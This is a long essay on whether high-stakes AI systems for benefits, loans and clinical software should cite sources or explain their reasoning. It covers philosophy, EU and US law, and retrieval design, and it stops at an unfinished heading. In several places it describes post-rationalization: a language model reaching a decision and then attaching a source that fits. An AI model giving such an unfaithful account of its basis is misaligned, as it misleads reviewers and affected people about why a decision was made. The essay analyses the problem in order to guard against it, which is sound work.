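# Cited sources or explanations of model reasoning in high-stakes AI decisions

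## What a citation shows and what an explanation shows

Public agencies, banks and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a treatment. A mistake can deprive someone of income or harm their health, so the official or clinician who checks the system's output (the reviewer) and the person the decision is about (the affected person) both need some account of that output. The system can cite documents that support its output, or it can come with an explanation of the computation behind it. These serve different purposes, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A citation gives the reader something to check the output against, while an explanation, if it is correct, describes what produced the output.

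The account an organisation can give of an AI output depends on the kind of system it runs. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and draft letters. On its own, it relies on patterns learned in training and cannot consult a case file. Developers often add retrieval, a step in which the system searches a document store and gives the language model the passages it finds along with the question. The output is source-grounded if each claim links to a passage in an identified document and a reader can open that passage. A scoring model combines a fixed set of data fields, such as income and outstanding debt, into a number, using a formula that its developers fitted to past cases. Its output has no source passage to link to, but the organisation can add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the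 output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards.

### Two invented cases

The following two cases are invented. In the first, a woman applies for a mobility benefit payable to anyone who cannot walk more than 50 metres. Her file holds a January letter in which her doctor wrote that she "walks to the shop", and a June report in which a physiotherapist measured her walking distance at 30 metres. A system that combines retrieval with a language model recommends refusal and cites the January letter.

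The citation is genuine, and the reviewing official can find the words in the letter. But the doctor gave no distance, and if the shop is 25 metres from her door, the letter is consistent with the report. The letter supports the statement that she walks to the shop, but not the conclusion that she can walk more than 50 metres. The later, measured evidence suggests that she can't, so on this file she should get the benefit.

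The official also cannot tell from the citation how the system came to recommend refusal. The search may never have returned the June report. The model may have had both documents and given the letter more weight, or it may have arrived at refusal on some other basis and then attached a source that fitted (post-rationalization). It therefore helps to distinguish citation support, which is whether the passage backs the claim, from citation faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the passage in producing the claim.

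The other case is a loan. A scoring model takes in a man's income, debts, missed payments and time at his current address. It returns a score below the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses the loan. There is no document the model could cite. The bank can and should check that each field is correct, but correct fields alone don't give a reason for refusing him. So it runs a post-hoc method, which attributes most of the low score to his debts. Unlike the link to the January letter, this attribution is a claim about the model's arithmetic, which nobody can confirm by opening a file.

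### Justification, cause and reliability

When the woman or the man asks "why?", they may be asking whether the facts and the rules justify the output, what caused it, or whether the system is reliable, meaning that it gets cases of this sort right often enough. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The refusal of the mobility benefit is unjustified whatever caused it, and would be even if the system had handled the previous thousand claims correctly. A system that does little better than a coin toss will still sometimes recommend what the file supports.

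Philosophers have long distinguished what justifies an action from what causes it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) do so by separating normative reasons, which count in favour of an action by some standard, from motivating reasons, which move a person to act. In their example, John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he knew that his doctor could run the test without putting anyone else at risk.

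In the benefit case, the June measurement is a normative reason for paying, meaning that it counts in favor of paying whether or not the system ever processed it. A citation points to a possible normative reason. A post-hoc explanation of the loan refusal is meant to give something closer to a motivating reason, the kind a person acts on, although a scoring model's decisions have causes rather than motives.

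Babic and colleagues think that post-hoc methods usually break this promise. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single applicant, so that the simple model refuses him too, and presents its coefficients as the explanation. Because the simple model approximates the original only near that applicant, another applicant would get different coefficients, and neither set shows how the original model works. The objection is strongest when a bank presents the coefficients as a description of how its model decides. It is weaker against the modest claim that the score behaves in a certain way near this one applicant.

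### Are checkable grounds enough?

If explanations of this sort fail, perhaps they are unnecessary. Babic and colleagues come closest to the view that checkable grounds suffice, although they write about moral justification, not links to documents. Their best argument is an analogy with appeal courts. In the American federal courts, an appeal judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeal judge does not ask whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police. Even the trial judge may not know what really moved him. They argue that the same standard should apply to automated decisions, including loans, because a right to a justification is what matters to the people subject to them, and that people can come to trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable even if nobody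 can explain it.

An explanation also doesn't make a bad decision acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donor organs that gives lower priority to any patient who drives a red sports car. People would understand this rule but still not trust it.

Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant on appeal, however good his written reasons. This limits their argument, because the causes of a decision matter when they are bad enough, and someone who reads only the reasons cannot tell whether they are. They grant that decision-makers can produce false justifications, but answer that a stated reason at least gives others something to scrutinise.

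This is more reassuring in some cases than in others. The benefit claimant can do nearly everything she needs with documents. She can show that the refusal was unfounded by comparing the June report with the January letter, without knowing how the model reached its decision. She does need the whole file, because the cited passage alone would have misled her. The loan applicant is worse off. Suppose the bank justifies the refusal by his debts, which are high, but his low score came mainly from a recent change of address. The debts are a reasonable justification, but when he pays them off and applies again, the bank still refuses him.

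Babic and colleagues see a further limit on what a citation can do. They insist that justification is moral reasoning that people should do themselves, because machines are good at retrieving facts and much less good at weighing competing values. On that view, the official still has to judge what the cited letter is worth.

### The case for explaining decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that both decision-makers and affected people need explanations. Decision-makers need them, he argues, because a person usually stands between the system and the final decision, and a good system achieves little if that person uses it badly. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 55.5%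 without the help and 53.9% with it, because in most disagreements they stuck to their own answer. Professional recruiters in a study by Dell'Acqua instead relied on the AI too much. Those with an 85% accurate assistant made less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Buijsman reasons that explanations would make it easier to see whether the system has picked up on the right features.

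The argument for giving affected people explanations doesn't depend on better results. Buijsman collects several versions of this argument. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh holds that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests and navigate systems of rules. Seth Lazar holds that AI systems create power over people, and that this power needs democratic legitimacy even when it serves the common good. Someone may also accept every fact in the file but dispute the reasoning, which is hard to do if nobody has disclosed it.

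Loi, Ferrario and Viganò make a less demanding proposal in *Transparency As Design Publicity* (2019). They object to equating the explanation of an opaque model with post-hoc accounts of its decisions. As Buijsman describes their approach, which they call design publicity, the organisation discloses what the system is for, how its developers turned that goal into specifications, and how well it meets the goal. He thinks this equips people to protest against a system as a whole. It doesn't help much with a single refusal, which can be mistaken even if the system is acceptable overall.

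Existing explanations of model reasoning mostly don't work, as Buijsman acknowledges. In most of the studies he reviews, people performed little or no better when they saw which features weighed most or which change would have flipped the output. He blames the explanation methods, since people in such studies also came no closer to understanding the system. He also points to a few experiments in which explanations tailored to the task reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI outputs. His reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and few experiments have tested the prediction that real understanding helps.

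Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would replace the opaque model with one that people can follow. Buijsman instead requires that someone be able to explain the decision, and he lets the system stay opaque if its role allows that. One of his examples is a health insurer whose model scores incoming claims. The insurer pays the high-scoring claims automatically and passes the rest to an employee, who judges them without any AI assistance and can therefore give the grounds for every refusal. A benefits agency could copy this by letting the system approve clear claims and sending the others to an official, with the complete file and no recommendation. One weakness is that an employee who knows the easy approvals have been removed may be suspicious of the remaining claims, even though the insurer presents them as complicated ones that need human attention.

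### Proven accuracy

Alex London, a philosopher who writes on medicine, doubts that doctors should insist on explanations when a system has proved reliable. As Buijsman reports the argument, medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it would be odd to hold software to a higher standard. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which has relieved pain for decades although nobody fully understands how. Trust in a drug rests on trials and on the institutions that oversee them. And a hospital that picks a less accurate system because its doctors can understand it will miss illnesses that the opaque system would have detected.

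Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman also places among the defenders of opaque systems, require both good test results and expert knowledge that supports the link between input and output. A model built to predict criminality from photographs of faces would fail the second requirement however well it did in testing.

Buijsman's main reply, the one about recruiters and hotel reviews, is that a system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. London's argument also works best where somebody can later find out who was right, as when a biopsy shows whether there was a tumour. It fits the two invented cases poorly. The bank never learns whether the man it refused would have repaid. The benefits agency can compare the system's recommendations with its officials' past decisions, but that measures agreement with the officials, even where they were wrong. An accuracy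 figure also covers many claims together, so it can't show whether the system was right about the one claim that the woman with the physiotherapist's report is disputing.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a systematised review of the debate, finds a compelling case against opaque medical AI that acts autonomously, but no equally compelling case against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

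### The double-standard argument

If an official without a computer had refused the mobility benefit and cited the January letter, nobody would have asked what went on in her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics often hold machines to a standard that people could never meet. They collect evidence that people are poor at reporting how they make decisions. One researcher they quote thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one, though grooming is unlikely to appear among the stated reasons. Judges may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for precedents that support it. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports an explanation from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people demand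 less of human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand them.

Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to explanation but dispute what form it should take. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain behaviour: physics, design, and beliefs and aims (the "intentional stance"). If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is a complete explanation, and a better one than a catalogue of her brain states. They argue that an algorithm's decisions should likewise be explained at the level of reasons. The explanation might list how much weight each factor had. Or it might be counterfactual, stating a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest insurance tier with 10% or less of his driving at night.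 They think the transparency required should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, but they allow for a stricter standard for machines if these become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute the premise that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that the conclusion follows. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so people have learned to expect the ways they go wrong. AI systems differ in their data and instructions, change quickly, and may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot. This contrast is slightly overstated, since human judgments of the same facts also vary, often for no reason anyone can find. But Hill's argument needs only a difference of degree, which is plausible.

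In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that reasons are not always the right level of explanation. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. In the language of beliefs and aims, the stability software "believed" that the aircraft was going up and "decided" to push the nose down. This description is correct, but to prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does because they can inspect and alter its design far more easily than the wiring of a brain.

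Günther and Kasirzadeh have the stronger argument on this point, as the invented cases show. An official who cites the January letter may sincerely give the wrong answer when asked whether she read the June report. The agency's system can record which documents the search passed to the model, as part of the output's provenance. If the June report is missing from that record, the agency has found at least one cause of the bad recommendation without looking inside the model. If the report is there, the agency still has to find out whether the model used it, which is harder. The bank can rerun the scoring model with the man's debts set to zero and every other field unchanged, a test that nobody can run on a loan officer.

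## What the law requires a decision-maker to show

The law that governs a decision determines whether an organisation has to run checks like these and tell anyone the results. Some laws protect the professional who uses the system, and others protect the person it affects. Depending on the law, the organisation may have to show the sources, the logic of the system or the reasons in the individual case.

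Lawmakers and courts required decision-makers to give reasons long before anyone automated decisions. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) group the purposes of this requirement by who benefits. Decision-makers who must give reasons tend to take more care. For the affected person, reasons acknowledge her autonomy and support due process, since she can't contest reasons she hasn't been given. Reasons also strengthen the authority of the whole system by making it accountable and legitimate and by guiding people in later cases.

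Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that automated explanations perform only the last of these functions well. A model feels no pressure from having to explain itself, and a machine-generated explanation probably doesn't show anyone respect. But it can still persuade people to trust the system. In their view, this is dangerous when nothing else makes the system trustworthy. Their argument is strongest where software writes the refusal letter and no employee reads it. It is weaker against legal duties to explain, because those duties fall on the bank or the agency. A bank that must state accurate reasons for every refusal has a motive to reject a model whose reasons it can't establish.

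### Advice to clinicians in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

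The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation. This guidance isn't binding. Failing a criterion doesn't make software illegal, but it does make it a device, so the developer generally has to meet the FDA's device requirements. The fourth criterion is therefore a condition of an exemption and doesn't give patients a right to any information.

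The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and which inputs it needs, including how to obtain them and how good the data must be. They should also describe in plain language how the software arrives at recommendations, what data they built it on and how it performed in validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Developers should identify the underlying sources, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version. For each patient, the output should flag missing or unexpected data, and it helps if the clinician can see how the logic applied, such as which of the patient's details matched which guideline criteria. The recommendations also cover proprietary software. The FDA warns against overloading clinicians and wants the most relevant information first.

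One of the FDA's examples of success is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it implements and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each option.

One of the FDA's examples of failure is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The clinician doesn't learn which information the software takes from the patient's record, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another example is software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The mammogram software mainly lacks an explanation and the depression software mainly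 lacks sources, and either gap is enough to fail. A developer therefore can't satisfy the FDA just by having a language model link each recommendation to a guideline. However, the FDA doesn't recommend testing whether the stated basis actually produced the recommendation.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion however well the developer documents it, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Sepsis alarms and software that tells a hospital whether to transfer a stroke patient both fail for this reason. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can fall outside the FDA's oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

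The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls the FDA's reliance on automation bias controversial. Doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and the FDA's only citation for the effect is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, which is weak support for a claim about modern hospitals. But the simpler point that people cannot review evidence they have no time to read does not depend on that paper.

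### Data protection law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights directly to the affected person. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data and, at least for decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

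Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that it did. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

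The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, one that let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet this standard even if its system is complex. The court added that, for a credit profile like hers, the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the bank in the invented loan case could give one by telling the man how much lower his debts would have had to be.

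An explanation that is easy to follow but wrong doesn't satisfy the words "actually applied", so Dun & Bradstreet must also account for any difference between the score it sent CK and the one behind the refusal. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify what the company told her. The CJEU didn't adopt those proposals. CK can insist on accurate input data and a true explanation, but she has limited means to check whether the explanation is true.

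If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The company can't make that decision itself. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

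All this depends on the decision being solely automated, a category that is broader than it sounds. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The loan refusal clearly qualifies, because it follows from a score below a threshold. The benefit refusal is less clear, because an official reviews the recommendation. If the official really does assess the file, the claimant probably has no right under Article 15 to the logic of the system. The GDPR would then mostly give her access to the sources, since she can still demand a copy of her personal data, including what the January letter and the June report say about her.

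### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Both invented cases would fall under Annex III.

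Article 13 sets out what the company that supplies a system (the provider) must tell the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and the instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Neither article requires a link to a source document or gives the affected person anything directly.

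Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, describes it as cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR. That slightly overstates its reach, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It adds most for people like the benefit claimant. The agency would have to tell her that a system recommended refusal, how the official used the recommendation, and that the decision depended on the January letter. A link to the letter alone wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show the system's role. The text doesn't make clear whether the agency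 would also have to admit that the search missed the June report.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

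Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amended it nor gave it a new date. Under the amended text of *Article 113*, which Holistic AI reproduces, any provision without its own date applies from 2 August 2026. People therefore appear to have been able to request these explanations since then.

A deployer could resist such a request by arguing that no Annex III system is high-risk yet, because Article 6(2), the rule that classifies these systems, has been postponed. The counterargument is that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, and that legislators postponed other provisions by name but not Article 86.

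The deployer's other argument is stronger. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, this would let the bank refuse an Article 86 request about its existing scoring model, perhaps indefinitely, and let the benefits agency refuse one until 2030.

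The text supports either reading, and a court may have to choose. Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, is also on hold until December 2027. Until then, someone may have a right to an explanation without knowing that a system was involved. Deployers would still do well to answer requests now, because the information is much easier to assemble when the decision is made than years later.

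### Refused credit in the United States

American credit law requires a lender to show much less about the system and more about the individual refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice of refusal (an adverse action notice) must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that he can request them. A statement that he failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough.

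Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, though according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help him. The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against him, so "length of residence" is enough. If the bank refused the man in the loan case mainly because he had recently moved, it can't cite only his debts, but it doesn't have to tell him how long he would need to stay at his address.

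The commentary allows more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who passed or only just passed the threshold, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

The choice of comparison group can change which reason ranks first. Suppose the man gets 20 points for his debts and 5 for his time at his address. If applicants around the threshold average 35 and 25, he is 15 points behind on debts and 20 behind on address, so his address ranks first. If all applicants average 42 and 18, he is 22 points behind on debts and 13 behind on address, so his debts rank first. A notice that lists four reasons would probably include both. With dozens of factors, though, the choice of group can determine which ones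 the notice omits, even though every figure is correct.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it isn't the real one. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

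The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of either circular before relying on it. The lender's basic duty doesn't depend on the circulars, because the Act itself requires specific reasons and the official commentary requires them to be accurate. The Act also gives a lender that follows the commentary in good faith a defence that following the circulars never provided.

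None of these rules requires the bank to show the man a source document. But if the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and lets him obtain the report and dispute errors in it.

### Public agencies and the record

A public agency has duties that a bank doesn't. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written application must usually give a brief statement of its grounds. A court reviewing the decision looks at the whole record of material that was before the agency. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court held that judges must take account of evidence against the agency's decision as well as evidence for it. An official who cites the January letter and never mentions the June report is therefore in a weak position, even though her citation is genuine.

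An agency can't defend a decision in court with reasons it didn't rely on when it made the decision. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company's reorganisation was before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC refused to let them profit from the purchase. The SEC believed it was applying principles that courts had already settled, but the Supreme Court found that courts had not settled them. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's own experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider that ground because the SEC itself had not relied on it.

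The most important limit on this rule came from the same case. When the matter returned to the SEC, the agency made essentially the same order, this time for reasons drawn from its own experience and the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A claimant who wins a challenge may therefore get a new decision but no money. Judges will also uphold a poorly written decision if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it, and they needn't send a case back when the law allows only one outcome.

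*Chenery* stops an agency from changing its reasons after a decision, but a language model's post-rationalization can still be used if the official adopts it and puts it on the record before she signs. Courts seldom examine whether the recorded reasons were the real ones. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning an official about how he had reached his decision, and later cases have generally required strong evidence of bad faith before allowing such questioning.

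Administrative law, like the appeal courts that Babic and colleagues take as their model, mainly tests whether the stated grounds hold up. One exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. But a system that attaches a plausible source to a conclusion isn't acting in bad faith, and its operators may not know that it does this.

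It is also uncertain whether the AI recommendation belongs in the record. The fact that the official considered it suggests that it does. But the agency could argue that the recommendation resembles a colleague's draft, which federal agencies normally leave out as internal deliberation. Either way, an agency that wants to defend its decisions should keep the recommendation and the list of retrieved documents, because without them it may be unable to show what material the official had.

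The Administrative Procedure Act and *Chenery* bind federal agencies, and states have their own versions. Constitutional due process applies to both federal and state agencies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on. The woman in the invented case is applying for a benefit, not already receiving one, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants have the same protection.

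The table sets out what each regime requires.

| Regime | Who receives the information | Sources | Logic of the system | Reasons in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion (a condition of exemption) | The clinician | Identified sources, with date or version | Method, data and validation, in plain language | How the logic applied to the patient, and which data were missing |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The affected person, on request | A copy of her personal data | Procedure and principles actually applied, at least for solely automated decisions | Which of her data the system used; sometimes, what change would have altered the result |
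| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses) | The deployer and its reviewers | None required | Purpose, accuracy, risks and limits | Enough to interpret and override an output |
| AI Act, Article 86 (not postponed, but its present reach is disputable) | The affected person, on request | None expressly required | The role the system played | The main elements of the decision |
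| Regulation B | The credit applicant | None required | None required | The specific principal reasons, usually no more than four |
| US federal administrative law | The affected person and the reviewing court | The record before the agency | None expressly required | The grounds the agency relied on when it decided |

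## Building outputs that cite their sources

How well an agency can show its sources depends on how it builds the system. Most published designs retrieve documents before writing the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found this order in 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents. In the mobility benefit case, each stage of such a system can lose the June report in a new way, and later stages rarely recover it.

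### Choosing the documents

The benefit case needs two collections: the claimant's file and the rulebook, which contains the 50-metre test and the guidance on applying it. The file grows while the claim is open, and the rules change separately, so the agency should record when each version of a rule took effect and what replaced it. The date on the cover doesn't show whether a rule is still in force. The same is true of the four American guidelines, dated from 2019 to 2026, that the system in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to answer clinical questions.

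The agency also needs proof that the letter on file today is the one the system read. It can store a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a character. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of research claims, recorded hashes for 16 of its 17 archived sources. A full-text search of the archive then showed that one recorded quotation appeared nowhere in its source, because the sentence had come from a table cell, not the prose. A hash would not have caught this because the file was intact.

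The June report may already be missing at this point. If the physiotherapist sent it on paper, the scanner may have produced an image with no readable text, and a text search will skip it without warning. The agency should compare the list of documents it received with the list of those the system can read.

### Splitting and searching

Developers usually divide documents into passages before searching them. Short passages match a query precisely but lose their context. If a document is split between the heading "Walking test" and the result "30 metres", the second passage contains the distance but not the test it came from. Splitting documents between sections avoids most of this problem.

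A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A vector search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks passages by how close the lists are. Either can put the wrong document first. If the query asks how far the claimant can walk and the physiotherapist wrote "ambulation 30 m", a keyword search will rank the doctor's "walks to the shop" higher.

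Zhang and colleagues instead gave a language model a summary of every section and let it choose which sections to read. They had written each test question from a known section, so they could check whether the search found it. Their method returned fewer sections than keyword or vector search and included the right one more often. But each question had only one right section. The benefit claim depends on two documents that disagree, and a search that returned only the January letter could pass this kind of test.

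Search quality probably matters more than any later choice. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval raised citation correctness from 27% to 77% on a fact-checking dataset when the model cited as it wrote.

For a short file, the agency can skip the search and give the model everything. This removes the risk of search errors, but the order of the documents may still matter. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave models an average of five documents per biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two. That figure overstates the bias toward early documents if the dataset tends to list the most useful ones first. Still, files are often in date order, so such a bias would favor older documents. As a simple precaution, the agency can run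 the case again with the order reversed and, if the result changes, send the case to an official without a recommendation.

### Deciding whether there is enough evidence

A search that ranks passages always puts one at the top, even when nothing in the file answers the question, so the system needs a way to abstain. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which answers questions about research papers, instructs the model to return an empty list for any document with nothing relevant.

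That wouldn't help the claimant, because the January letter is relevant but not sufficient. The agency can get a stricter check from the rule itself by listing what a decision on the 50-metre test requires: a distance, the date it was observed, and who observed it. The letter has no distance, so the system should search the whole file again. If it still finds none, it should ask for one or hand the case to an official, and it should never treat the gap as evidence that she can walk. It should also abstain when two documents conflict.

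Strict rules send more cases to officials and reduce the savings that led the agency to buy the system. The agency should accept some lost savings, because taking up an official's time with an unnecessary referral is less harmful than wrongly refusing a disabled woman income she is entitled to.

### Citing while writing

Once the system has its evidence, the model can cite as it writes. Zhang and colleagues told their models to write each claim as a separate sentence, followed by a marker containing the section's identifier and a short exact quotation. Separate sentences make checking easier. In "She walks to the shop, so she can walk more than 50 metres", a single citation would seem to cover both claims when only the first is supported. In their tests, even exact quotations often supported only part of the claim.

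A model told to quote exactly may not do so. *EVis+* (2026), a tool for exploring geoscience literature, produced 1,338 supposed quotations, of which only 24.1% matched the source exactly. Most of the others were close, but 7.3% had no adequate match in the literature. Recent models can do much better, and most of the fourteen that Zhang and colleagues tested attached exact quotations to over 90% of their claims. A few lines of ordinary code can catch the remaining errors by searching for each quotation in the cited document. Zhang and colleagues' check allows differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. A benefits agency should be stricter about ellipses, since one could replace the word "not".

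The developer can also make misquotation impossible. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested two methods. The first restricts the model, whenever it is writing a quotation, to words that continue a passage in the source. The second lets the model write freely, then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar real passage. They scored both out of 100 on how well the quotations matched reference passages. On one general-knowledge dataset, a small model scored 12.8 with instructions alone, 55.1 with the restriction and 61.9 with the replacement. On biomedical questions, however, the replacement lowered another model's score from 28.8 to 20.9. Both methods guarantee that the quoted words appear in the source, but the model can still quote the wrong passage. An agency that replaces quotations should keep the originals, because otherwise nobody will know how often the model misquotes.

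In the same experiments, the models tended to leave out citations when the question called for a yes or no. This matters for eligibility decisions, which can involve questions such as "Can she walk more than 50 metres?" It is safer to ask first what each document says about her walking distance, and only then whether she qualifies.

### Adding citations afterwards

Alternatively, the model can finish its answer before a second step looks for sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with this approach in high-stakes work. On one question-answering dataset, the most advanced method of this kind supplied 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for the most advanced method that cited while writing. On the fact-checking dataset, citing afterwards again supplied more of the expected citations (74% against 27%), but citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against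 75%), so the better method there depends on which matters more. Nearly all these tests used one small model from 2024, so the figures may not carry over to current systems.

The recommendation makes sense for a research summary, where the reader wants as many useful sources as possible, but it is much harder to accept for a benefit refusal. A step that searches for support for "she can walk more than 50 metres" will find the January letter but is not set up to look for the June report. This builds post-rationalization into the design. An agency that uses such a step should at least run a matching search for evidence against the conclusion and show the official both results.

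### Choosing the quotations first

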